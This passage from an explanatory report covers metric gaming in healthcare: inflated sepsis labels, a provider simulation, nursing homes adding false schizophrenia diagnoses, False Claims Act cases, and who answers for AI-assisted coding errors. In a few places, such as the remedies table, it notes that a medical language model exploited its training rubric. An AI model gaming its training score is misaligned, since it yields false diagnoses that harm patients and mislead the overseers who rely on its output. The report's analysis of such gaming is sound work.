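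The opposite mistake is to drop a target but keep a model that learned from it. Suppose a hospital stops rewarding its wards for recording sepsis, but its model has learned from two years of inflated diagnoses. The model will go on labelling mild infections as sepsis until somebody retrains it. Even if the hospital retrains it every month on the last 24 months of records, three quarters of the labels will still predate the change after six months. The old labels will all be gone after two years, but if clinicians have been accepting the model's suggestions in the meantime, the new labels will contain the same error.

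### Remedies that fit, and what they cost

| Source of the gaming | Remedy | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Model exploiting its training score | Correct the labels or rubric, train again, and test on criteria kept out of training | Physicians' time, and fresh testing before use |
| Clinicians adapting to a displayed target | Stop judging them on the score, or take the measurement out of their hands | Less attention to the measured care, or new equipment |
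| Institution adapting to payment or ranking | Change what earns money, and have outsiders check the records | Audits, mistakes that hurt honest institutions, and a weaker incentive to improve |

Even a remedy aimed at the right party may work only partly. Regrouping the rubric recovered less than half of what the medical language model had lost. Automatic blood pressure monitors removed many of the flattering readings at the American clinics, but the suspicious excess of 138s remained.

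Ending a payment has the best-documented drawbacks. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* compared Scotland, which stopped paying family doctors for meeting QOF targets in 2016, with England, which continued. Recorded quality in Scotland fell on 12 of 16 indicators after one year and was still lower on 10 after three years. As in the wider review by Ho and colleagues, recorded performance fell most for complex tasks such as foot screening, but recorded control of blood pressure and blood sugar also worsened substantially.

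Removing a payment also does not simply undo the effect of introducing it. Ho and colleagues could compare the two for 14 sets of indicators. Recorded quality was a median of 1.4 percentage points above its earlier trend three years after payment began, and 3.9 points below its earlier trend three years after payment ended. A government that ends a target because it did little good may therefore still see recorded quality fall.

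### A simulated hospital

Researchers can change one signal at a time in a simulation, which is hard to do in a real hospital. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such simulation, called Medi-Sim. Patients arrive at random, each with a true level of complexity. A coder chooses the diagnosis group that determines the payment, weighing the extra income from exaggeration against the expected audit penalty and a built-in ethical cost. Teams then accept, postpone or reject patients and decide how much effort to spend on each. The hospital collects its payments and divides a bonus pool among the teams, giving more to those with higher measured scores.

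In simplified form, each team tries to increase

value = α × (revenue − cost) + β × patients' health + bonus − fatigue

where α is the weight on money and β is the weight on health. The score that determines the bonus is

measured score = health − 0.5 × waiting − 0.5 × rejections − 0.3 × cost

so the simulation tracks both the score and the health it is supposed to reflect. Providers can game the rules through coding, selection of patients, delay, effort and triage. Wang and colleagues changed one rule at a time and averaged the results over 30 runs of 200 periods each.

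With money and health weighted equally, more frequent coding audits cut the upcoding rate from 0.636 to 0.001. But closing off upcoding more than doubled the selection of simpler patients, which an auditor who looked only at bills would have missed.

Audits that stop exaggerated diagnoses can give a hospital a reason to turn away complex patients. In a hypothetical case, a complex patient costs $10,000 to treat and brings in $9,500, and an exaggerated diagnosis worth another $1,000 turns the $500 loss into a $500 profit. Once audits stop the exaggeration, the hospital loses money on that patient. A simple patient who costs $4,000 and brings in $5,000 is profitable either way.

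In the simulated bonus experiment, measured performance and true health were negatively correlated even with no bonus (−0.447), so the score was a bad proxy from the start. Raising the bonus pool to 15 took the correlation to −0.839, although the smallest bonus made it slightly less negative. This is probably because each extra unit of effort in the simulation adds less health and more cost than the one before. A team that does more for its patients can therefore lose more points on cost than it gains on health, and a larger bonus gives teams more reason to avoid that loss.

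A seemingly harmless remedy, spare capacity that managers can move between teams, also backfired when it went to the teams with the best scores. The average wait rose from 1.88 to 2.23 periods, but it didn't change when the same capacity was allocated in fixed shares.

These results are synthetic, and Wang and colleagues didn't fit Medi-Sim to any real hospital. The providers follow fixed formulas, so they can't invent a new form of gaming or learn how to fool an auditor. One set of motives drives every response, so some migration of gaming between channels is nearly built in. The simulation demonstrates well that auditing one channel can make another worse, but it is poor evidence of how much worse it would get in practice.

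The simulation is also an imperfect test of the argument from separate signals. It can't cleanly compare a remedy for staff with one for the institution, because each team's motives combine the hospital's profit with the staff's bonus and fatigue. It also has no trained models among its providers.

### Nursing homes that changed the diagnosis

American nursing homes have used antipsychotics, which treat schizophrenia, to control the behaviour of residents with dementia, although the drugs raise these residents' risk of death. CMS publishes the percentage of long-stay residents who receive antipsychotics and counts it towards each home's star rating. The metric leaves out residents with schizophrenia and two rarer conditions. According to CMS's *National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes*, the percentage fell from 23.9% in late 2011 to 14.2% in mid-2025.

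Some nursing homes found it easier to lower their reported percentage of residents on antipsychotics by adding schizophrenia diagnoses, which exclude residents from the measure, than by prescribing less. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reviewed 40 inspections from 2018 to 2021. Its report, *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026), describes staff adding the diagnosis to the records of residents who had no symptoms. At one home, the reported percentage fell from more than 80% to 5% within a few years as the diagnoses accumulated.

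Software, staff and companies all contributed to the added schizophrenia diagnoses. At some homes, the electronic record system flagged residents who were taking an antipsychotic without a schizophrenia diagnosis and prompted nurses to add one. At others, staff printed lists of names for clinicians. Some staff said they were following company policy. Company officials told staff at two homes to use the diagnosis for anyone with a condition under a "schizophrenia umbrella", which covered more than 200 conditions, including epilepsy and alcoholism. Staff at one home said that their director of nursing, acting for the company, refused to sign residents' assessments until they added the diagnosis.

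At a home like that, the company could still have used printed lists if the alert had been switched off, and its order would have stood even if the nurses had been disciplined. CMS has told its inspectors to consider reporting clinicians who make false diagnoses to their licensing boards. This suits the case of the medical director who diagnosed a 77-year-old without seeing or evaluating them, but it is a poor remedy where staff objected and the company overruled them. HHS OIG also recommends comparing homes that share an owner, which is more likely to expose a company policy.

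HHS OIG selected these inspections partly because they had found such problems, so they don't show how common the practice was. Broader data suggest it wasn't confined to a few homes. ECRI's *High Use of Psychotropic Drugs, Unsupported Schizophrenia Diagnoses among Nursing Home Residents* (2022) reports a 194% rise in unsupported schizophrenia diagnoses from 2015 to 2019. *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use* compared homes' reports with Medicare claims. In almost a fifth of cases where a reported diagnosis excused antipsychotic use, the claims had no matching diagnosis. Some of these diagnoses may have been genuine but never billed.

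Prescribing also moved to other drugs. An earlier HHS OIG report, quoted by the residents' advocacy group Consumer Voice, found that the share of residents prescribed antipsychotics fell from 31% in 2011 to 22% in 2019. Over the same years, the share prescribed anticonvulsants, epilepsy drugs that can also stabilise mood, rose from 28% to 40%. The share prescribed any psychotropic drug, a group that includes both, stayed at about 80%.

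The rise in anticonvulsant prescriptions looks like pressure migration, because the star rating counted antipsychotics and not anticonvulsants. But HHS OIG didn't assess whether the prescriptions were medically necessary, and doctors also use some anticonvulsants for nerve pain, so part of the rise may be unrelated to the metric.

CMS eventually aimed its remedies at the homes' ratings. Since early 2023 it has routinely audited schizophrenia diagnoses. A home that fails gets one star for quality for six months and loses a star from its overall rating, according to LeadingAge's *CMS Shares Additional Information on Schizophrenia Audits*. CMS paused these penalties and planned to resume them in September 2025, as LeadingAge New York's *CMS to Lift Temporary Pause in Quality Measures Rating Adjustments* (2025) reports. HHS OIG's inspections took place before the audits began, so they can't show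 whether the audits worked.

CMS also changed the metric in January 2026. The new version uses insurance claims to find prescriptions the homes didn't report and to check the diagnoses that exempt a resident (CMS, *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare*, 2025). The new method raises the national percentage from 14.64% to 16.98%, with no change in prescribing. The 2.34-point difference roughly measures how much the old version missed, though some of it comes from prescriptions outside the old seven-day reporting window.

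The new method would probably have raised the 2011 figure of 23.9% too, so subtracting the new figure from it would not give the true improvement. The change does show that outside data can recover part of what the homes' own reports left out, but it does nothing about anticonvulsants.

### When a fix at the top is enough

One objection is that the signals aren't really separate. A payment to an institution can become a target for its staff, and what they write can become the training labels for a vendor's model. In the nursing homes, the company ordered some nurses to record false diagnoses, which the star rating rewarded. Without that reward, the company would have lost its main reason to give the order. The New Zealand study also supports starting at the top, because it traced high levels of gaming more to senior managers than to frontline staff.

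Another result from Medi-Sim seems to support the objection. Wang and colleagues had a language model propose changes to the hospital's rules and kept those that scored best. When the score rewarded only profit, upcoding rose from 0.758 to 0.807. When it combined funds with reputation and penalised harm to patients, the best program had no upcoding, rejected half as many patients as a profit-seeking program and kept three quarters of its funds. Giving the hospital a better objective had apparently eliminated upcoding without increasing another form of gaming, the rejection of patients.

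However, the search could also edit the formula the simulated coders used to choose a diagnosis group. Upcoding fell to zero because the winning program added a huge penalty for any large exaggeration directly to that formula. A real hospital could put a similar limit into its billing software, but that remedy would act on coding rather than on incentives at the top.

The objection holds where the lower signals come from the higher one and somebody updates them when it changes, but it fails where a party has other reasons to do the same thing. Medical directors also used false schizophrenia diagnoses to satisfy pharmacists who questioned the antipsychotics and to avoid citations from inspectors. They would still have both reasons if CMS dropped the drugs from the star rating. The objection also fails for a model whose training score never depended on the hospital's payments, as with the language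 models trained on medical rubrics.

A payer that suspects gaming throughout an institution has good reason to start with the incentives it sets. The institution still has to take the old targets off the screens and retrain any model that learned from the old records.

### How far a better metric can go

A payer can use an independent check or a better metric to reduce the reward for gaming before anyone has settled who is to blame. CMS's new metric catches an unsupported diagnosis whether a nurse, a doctor or a company was behind it. Physicians who re-read the sepsis hospital's charts would likewise find the 250 mild cases whether the model or the clinicians had added them. This is a strong advantage, and if these remedies helped in every case, identifying the responsible party might seem unnecessary.

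*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) sets out the trade-offs in designing such a metric. Using several metrics makes gaming harder, but not if people can exploit them all in the same way. For example, CMS could add anticonvulsants to its drug metric, but if the same diagnosis exempted a resident from both counts, one false entry would remove the resident from both.

Keeping a metric secret also prevents gaming for a while, but people gradually work out what earns the reward and may consider a hidden standard unfair. Secrecy lasts longer against a model, because it can't learn from test criteria that never influence its training. If developers keep choosing whichever version does best on the hidden test, though, the test becomes a target as well.

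Manheim also suggests setting some of the weights at random or after the work is done. A hospital that doesn't know which of ten indicators will count has less reason to distort any one of them. But it gets its feedback late, and whoever chooses the weights afterwards could favour particular hospitals. Drawing the weights at random by a method announced in advance reduces that risk.

A payer can also reward a hospital for reaching a standard rather than for the highest possible score. This reduces the pressure, but people may then aim just to meet the standard. Manheim gives the example of airlines scheduling crews for almost as many hours as the law allows, and the spike in departures just before New Zealand's six-hour limit is a medical equivalent. Another option is to drop the reward and use the metric only as a warning, as NHS Digital intends for its mortality indicator. Even that restriction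 may not last, as with England's reading test, which was introduced to identify children who needed help but soon became a way to judge their schools.

The easiest of Manheim's suggestions is to imagine, before launching a metric, how people might game it. Anyone who did this for the antipsychotic metric would have had a good chance of noticing that a schizophrenia diagnosis removes a resident from the count. The designers could then have tracked new diagnoses from the first day. HHS OIG now recommends that CMS track them and look for homes that often revise submitted assessments, but OIG lists the recommendation as unimplemented.

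Independent checks also have weaknesses. Clinicians supply the diagnoses on insurance claims too, so a home could pass CMS's new check by getting a doctor to put the false diagnosis on a bill, though a false bill carries more legal risk. Checks can also penalise homes that have done nothing wrong. CMS had to correct its new metric because it had wrongly counted some residents with a history of schizophrenia, according to WHCA's *CMS Updates Long Stay Antipsychotic Measure Calculation*. AHCA/NCAL's *Hospice Exclusion Correction Announced for the Long-Stay Antipsychotic Measure* reports that a later error brought in hospice residents, who made up about 2% of those counted.

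A better metric also can't fix a model that never receives it. If the sepsis hospital's payer adopted a mortality ratio that ignored diagnosis codes, the hospital's model would still flag 250 patients with ordinary infections as septic, and doctors who trusted it might give them unnecessary antibiotics.

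## Who should answer for it

If a doctor who trusts such a model gives an unnecessary antibiotic and the patient has a severe reaction, people will ask who is responsible. They may be asking who caused the harm, who could have prevented it, who is morally to blame, or who is legally liable. These questions can have different answers in the same case, and they also arise when the only harm is an inaccurate score or bill.

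### Four questions about one diagnosis

Suppose a coding program suggests sepsis for a patient who has a fever and an ordinary chest infection. A doctor with 40 suggestions to clear before the end of a shift accepts it without opening the chart. The hospital sends Medicare a larger bill, and its expected deaths go up. Six months earlier, the hospital's compliance office had told a manager that a third of the accepted sepsis suggestions had no support in the records, but the manager kept the target that doctors accept 80% of suggestions. The vendor had trained the program to predict which diagnoses insurers would pay for, because those labels were cheaper than physicians' reviews.

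| Party | Caused the false diagnosis? | Could have prevented it? | Morally to blame? | Liable to the government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Yes | No | No | No |
| Doctor | Yes | Yes, one chart at a time | Partly, given the workload | Possibly, if the doctor knew the suggestions were often wrong |
| Manager | Yes | Yes, by ending the target | Most of all | The hospital probably is, because the manager had the warning |
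| Vendor | Yes | Yes, by using better labels | Depends on what it told the hospital | Only if it knowingly caused false bills |
| Medicare | Yes, by paying more for sepsis | Partly, through audits | Very little | No |

Everyone in the table is a cause, so we can't single anyone out by causation alone. The manager never touched the patient's record but deserves most of the blame, and the hospital would probably pay.

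The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew similar distinctions with a story about a drunken sea captain who loses his ship. *Hart on Responsibility* lists the four senses of "responsibility" that Hart found. Role-responsibility is the duty that comes with a position, such as the captain's duty to keep the passengers safe. Causal responsibility is having brought something about. Liability-responsibility is being open to blame, punishment or a claim for compensation, and capacity-responsibility is being able to understand and control one's conduct.

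In Hart's example, a captain blames winter storms for the loss of his ship. A storm can be responsible only in the sense of causing something. The same is true of a coding program, which has no duties and lacks the capacities that blame requires. A party can also game a metric without intending to, so finding out who gamed it doesn't settle who is to blame.

### Many hands

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson named the difficulty of dividing blame within an organisation the "problem of many hands". His *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) is about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the whole group. Thompson thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and he defends holding individuals responsible for their own part.

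In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) holds a person responsible for an outcome only if what they did, or failed to do, was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

A person's act usually counts as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. In an organisation, this test excuses too many people. A coder who accepts a false suggestion can often say, truthfully, that a colleague would have accepted it otherwise. But if that excuse works for the first coder, it works for the colleague too, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore also counts an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had nobody else done enough to produce that outcome. The test of cutting one link at a time needs the same correction.

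Ignorance is no excuse if it is deliberate or negligent. An executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen it, if the executive was in a position to know that mistakes of that kind were likely. A manager who rewards doctors for accepting suggestions should expect careless acceptance, even without knowing which doctor will be careless. Similarly, an official who says "I had no choice" usually means that all the available choices were bad. The doctor with 40 suggestions could have accepted them unread, left them unanswered and missed the target, or stayed late. Having only bad options reduces the doctor's blame for accepting the suggestions unread but doesn't remove it.

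Thompson also recommends describing outcomes precisely. Somebody at this hospital is responsible for setting aside a warning from the compliance office, even if nobody is responsible for "the rise in coding at American hospitals".

The individual shares of blame may still not add up to the whole harm, for example when the harm comes from the prompts and the bonus together. Blaming only the organisation doesn't help, because then its members are either all equally guilty or all excused. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, proposes naming overseers in advance to watch how the organisation works and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect that job, everyone knows whom to hold responsible. A hospital could give one person outside the finance department the duty to check a sample of accepted suggestions every quarter. Thompson warns that overseers must be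 both independent and well informed, and that these requirements conflict, because much of what they must know comes from friends inside the organisation.

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) object that Thompson and others conclude too quickly that individual responsibility falls short in principle, an error they trace mainly to method. Responsibility may be divided among several parties rather than missing. In the sepsis case, the vendor can answer for the labels, the manager for the target and the doctor for the unread chart. The objection weakens the claim that some of the responsibility belongs to nobody, but it does less damage to Thompson's practical advice, which already depends on breaking an outcome into parts.

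### "The model did it"

The operator of an ordinary machine answers for what it does, as long as it works as the maker specified. The operator can control the machine because they can learn from the manual how it will behave. If it doesn't work as specified, the maker answers for it.

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines upset this arrangement. Their behaviour comes from data and can keep changing in use, so the maker can't predict it and the operator can't inspect the rules behind it. Nobody then has enough control to be blamed fairly, which Matthias called a responsibility gap.

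One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, intended for places with no senior pathologist. Its makers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. A false alarm may cause a healthy patient great distress and expense. Matthias holds that the programmer did everything possible and can't justly be blamed. Having a senior pathologist check every result would defeat the program's purpose. Systems that learn by trial and error also have to make mistakes in order to learn. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

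The trouble with this argument is that makers can foresee a kind of error even when they can't predict a particular one. The makers of the cancer program decided how many false alarms to accept for each cancer caught. They can be asked to defend that decision, even though they couldn't have predicted which patients would get a false alarm. Matthias concedes that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but adds that good average performance doesn't rule out individual errors. That is true, and it may clear the makers of blame for one patient's false alarm, but they and the buyer are still responsible for deciding that the program was good enough to use.

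Hospitals also tend to have more control than Matthias's examples suggest. The Lausanne sepsis model, for instance, changes only when staff deploy a new version.

"The model did it" may therefore be true about the cause, but it doesn't identify who is to blame and can hide decisions that people made. Developers choose the inputs, the verifier, when to stop training and the label, such as the cost of care in the Obermeyer team's study. Buyers choose the alert threshold and whether to run the program silently before launch. A hospital can set coding software to look for diagnoses to delete as well as add, and it decides whether to judge doctors by how often they agree with the software.

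Sometimes all those decisions were reasonable. If a vendor used the best labels available and disclosed the error rate, and the hospital tested the program and gave staff time to check its output, any remaining error may be nobody's fault. In that case Matthias is right, and it is sensible to spread the cost through insurance or taxation, as he describes for other blameless accidents.

### The nearest human

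People may also fill the gap by blaming whoever was closest. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The difference is that a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of its human operator.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators made a partial meltdown worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no gauge that directly showed the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down to fix a pipe that had been causing trouble for weeks. Thirty years later, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. They misread the situation,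 and the plane crashed, killing all 228 people on board. American reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

Elish points out that the rules encouraged this. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. So when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

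A doctor who approves coding suggestions can end up in the same position. If a proper check takes three minutes, 40 suggestions take two hours. When the hospital allows only ten minutes, the doctor signs every chart but does hardly any checking, and is the one who signed if an auditor later finds false diagnoses.

But the comparison could excuse doctors too easily. The pilots had about four minutes, amid alarms and misleading stall warnings, whereas a doctor completing a record after a visit can open the laboratory results and refuse the suggestion. Elish also relies on a few famous accidents, which can't show how often people blame the wrong person.

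Elish describes a case from the 1980s in which a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses. The lawsuits and press coverage focused on the machine and its manufacturer rather than the technicians. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had no sign of a malfunction apart from patients' reports of pain, and because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. False diagnoses also usually come to light slowly, through audits, which should give investigators time to look beyond the doctor who signed them.

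### What each party owes

Clinicians owe the patient an accurate record, whoever or whatever drafted it. Other doctors will rely on it, and a false sepsis diagnosis can affect the patient's treatment long after the bill is paid. This duty is the best argument for holding the signer responsible, and the argument is strongest when the signer had the facts and enough time to check them. The duty also includes speaking up when there isn't enough time.

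Managers can see the pattern across the hospital, while one clinician sees a few charts. Managers also decide how much time staff get and what earns a bonus. They have a partial defence if a vendor misled them about its product, but that defence weakens as soon as their own auditors report a problem.

A vendor that trains a program on paid claims and sells it as a tool for accurate diagnosis deserves a good part of the blame for false diagnoses, because the vendor knows what the program learned to predict and the hospital may have no way to find out. But the vendor doesn't see the patient, and a hospital can misuse a sound product by setting a quota for accepted suggestions.

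Payers and regulators choose the metric and attach money to it. They can reasonably argue that rewarding a low mortality ratio doesn't invite anyone to invent illnesses, and that every available metric is imperfect. Their defense is weaker when the loophole is easy to foresee, as with the schizophrenia exemption in the antipsychotic metric for nursing homes, or when they know about the loophole and leave it open.

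### Honest error and recklessness

Many hospitals handle individual mistakes with what safety specialists call a just culture. In the version engineer and lawyer David Marx set out for health care in 2001, the response depends on the kind of choice a person made, not on how much harm followed. Someone who makes a slip gets support, and the hospital looks for what made the slip likely. Someone who has drifted into a risky shortcut without seeing the danger gets coaching, and the hospital removes whatever rewarded the shortcut. Discipline is for recklessness, which means consciously taking a substantial, unjustified risk.

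A doctor who clicks on the wrong line has made a slip. A doctor who accepts suggestions unread because the whole department does has probably drifted into the habit. A doctor who sees normal test results and accepts the diagnosis anyway is being reckless, as was the medical director who diagnosed a nursing home resident without seeing them.

The argument for going easy on honest errors is practical as well as moral. Staff who expect punishment hide their mistakes and are less willing to say how they really fill in the records, so the hospital loses the information it needs to find the cause of a false score or correct a faulty program.

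But a hospital can be so lenient that nobody answers for anything. Thompson's example is the 9/11 Commission, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals. It attributed the government's failure partly to a lack of imagination and reported that "information was not shared", without saying who had failed to share it. Thompson argues that this weakened the commission's recommendations, since nobody can redesign a job without knowing what the person in it did and could have done instead. An inquiry may need to name people even if nobody will be punished. Sanctions also encourage care, provided they fall on people who could have acted differently.

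A common way to recognise an honest error, popularised by the psychologist James Reason, is to ask whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same in the same situation. This works badly where gaming is the norm. If every doctor in a department accepts suggestions unread, they all pass, and the reasoning comes close to the excuse that somebody else would have done it anyway. The hospital also has to ask whether a competent manager would have kept the 80% target after the compliance office's warning, because a just culture should cover the people who made the shortcut attractive as well as frontline staff.

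### What counts as knowing under the False Claims Act

American law draws a similar line for bills to the government. The False Claims Act (U.S. Code, 2010) applies to anyone who "knowingly presents, or causes to be presented" a false claim for federal money. The word "causes" means managers and vendors can be liable even if they never send a bill. The Act also covers false records that are material to such a claim, meaning they could influence payment.

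A person acts knowingly if they know the information is false, deliberately avoid finding out, or recklessly disregard whether it is true. The government doesn't have to prove a specific intent to defraud. The defendant owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty. If 250 false sepsis diagnoses each raised a Medicare bill by $5,000, the government would lose $1.25 million and the defendant would owe $3.75 million plus the penalty. A court may reduce the multiple to two if the defendant reports the violation within 30 days of learning of it, before any legal action has begun, and cooperates fully.

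An honest mistake can also turn into a violation later. The Act covers anyone who knowingly conceals, or improperly avoids, an obligation to repay the government, which can arise from keeping an overpayment. A hospital whose software produced false diagnoses that nobody suspected has not acted knowingly, but it would violate the Act if an audit revealed them and it then concealed the overpayment.

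Courts disagreed for years about how to treat defendants who rely on an unclear rule. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023, whistleblowers sued the SuperValu and Safeway pharmacy chains. Government insurance often paid no more for a drug than the pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. The chains sold many drugs at a discount but reported their higher list prices. There was evidence that they believed the discounted prices were the usual ones and tried to keep officials from finding out. A federal appeals court still ruled for the chains, because a reasonable person could have read "usual and customary" to mean the list price.

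The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. Whether a defendant acted knowingly depends on what it believed when it submitted the claim, so it can't rely on an interpretation that somebody else might honestly have held. The Court also explained the two lesser forms of knowledge. Deliberate ignorance means being aware of a substantial risk that a statement is false and intentionally not checking. Reckless disregard means being conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the claim is false and submitting it anyway, which is almost exactly the definition of recklessness in just culture. The Court sent the cases back without deciding whether the chains were liable.

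The ruling matters for AI coding because many diagnoses have more than one definition. Suppose a hospital's managers believe that only the stricter definition of sepsis justifies the higher payment, but set the software to use the looser one. If the bills are false, the managers can't escape liability just by showing that others might have thought the looser definition acceptable. Managers who honestly believed it was acceptable would have a good defence.

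Software has no beliefs, so the government must show what people knew, and in a hospital that knowledge may be scattered. The vendor knows the program's error rate, the manager knows what it earns, and the doctor knows the patient. In a 2010 case against the contractor SAIC, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let a jury establish a company's knowledge by adding up what different employees knew. The law reduces this version of the problem of many hands by also counting deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge, so one person who learns of a serious risk and goes ahead is enough. In the sepsis example, the compliance office's warning may therefore matter more in court than how the program works.

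A hospital can game a quality metric without being liable under the False Claims Act. For example, a hospital that reviews only the charts of patients who died may report a misleading mortality ratio without submitting any false bills. The Act also does not cover bills that private insurers pay with their own money.

### Two settlements

According to the Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the government accused the health care group of inflating its Medicare Advantage payments in California and Colorado from 2009 to 2018. Kaiser allegedly searched patients' histories for diagnoses it had not yet submitted, then urged doctors to add them to the notes of earlier visits, often months and sometimes more than a year afterward. The government alleged that Kaiser set goals for individual doctors and facilities, tied bonuses to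 those goals, and singled out those who fell short. It also alleged that Kaiser ignored warnings from its own doctors and compliance auditors.

Those are allegations, and no court has found Kaiser liable. In a statement quoted in the Contra Costa Herald's *Kaiser Permanente affiliates pay $556M to resolve False Claims Act allegations* (2026), the company said the settlement contains "no admission of wrongdoing" and concerns historical documentation practices. Two health plans and three medical groups agreed to pay. Two former employees who sued as whistleblowers, one of them a doctor, will receive $95 million of the money.

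KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement* describes the allegation as billing for conditions that patients didn't have. The department's announcement is more precise. Medicare accepts a diagnosis from an outpatient visit only if the condition required or affected care at that visit, so a code can be invalid even if the patient has the disease. The government alleged that many of the added diagnoses had nothing to do with the visit.

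The doctors made the entries, but no individual doctor is among the settling parties, so Elish's pattern doesn't hold here. Thompson's complaint about blaming only the organisation applies better, because the announcement doesn't name any manager who set the goals either.

The second case concerns Practice Fusion, which sold electronic record software to doctors. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* announced the company's settlement in 2020. In the criminal proceedings, the company admitted some of the allegations, including that it solicited and took kickbacks from a major opioid manufacturer in return for using its software to influence prescriptions. The manufacturer's marketing department paid nearly $1 million for an alert about pain and helped design it, and both companies expected the alert to increase prescriptions of extended-release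 opioids.

The rest remained allegations. The government said that Practice Fusion had made 13 similar arrangements, and that drug companies had helped choose the guidelines behind alerts, set the criteria for showing them and sometimes drafted the wording. It also said that the company had obtained official certification for its software by misrepresenting what the software could do, and that doctors who used it then made false statements when they applied for federal incentive payments. The phrase "causes to be presented" covers this situation, in which doctors made the claims and the vendor settled the case.

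Practice Fusion paid just over $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and agreed to pay about $118.6 million to settle the civil claims. Prosecutors charged it with two felonies but postponed the prosecution on conditions. One condition was that an independent body must approve any sponsored alert before doctors see it. This body is similar to the overseer Thompson recommends.

People wrote the criteria for Practice Fusion's alerts, and the company wasn't gaming a quality metric. But a doctor who saw an alert could hardly have known that a marketing department had helped choose the criteria. If the doctor had said "the software suggested it", that would have been true, but it would have left out the most important decision in the case.

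### Recent rules on AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the system did so autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else shares the fault. The law does not determine whether the vendor, the hospital or the doctor is responsible.

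Texas has put more of the duty on clinicians. Since September 2025, Senate Bill 1188 has let health practitioners use AI for diagnosis, provided they review the records it creates. This protects patients if practitioners have time for the review, but if they don't, the law could create the kind of crumple zone Elish describes.

Federal enforcement still relies on the False Claims Act. In July 2025 the Justice Department and the health department set up a joint working group on such cases. Its priorities include Medicare Advantage, the subject of the Kaiser case, and the manipulation of electronic record systems to drive inappropriate use of services, the subject of the Practice Fusion case.

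The European Union has focused on the maker. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after sale, so a maker can't avoid liability just because the system learned its behaviour later. This closes part of Matthias's gap for compensation, though it doesn't make anyone blameworthy. Makers can generally still defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI.

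The directive covers injury, damage to property and some loss of data, but not purely financial loss. A patient who had a severe reaction to an antibiotic given because of a defective sepsis model could claim against the model's maker. An insurer that paid a hospital a bonus for a misleading mortality ratio would instead have to rely on its contract with the hospital or on national fraud law.
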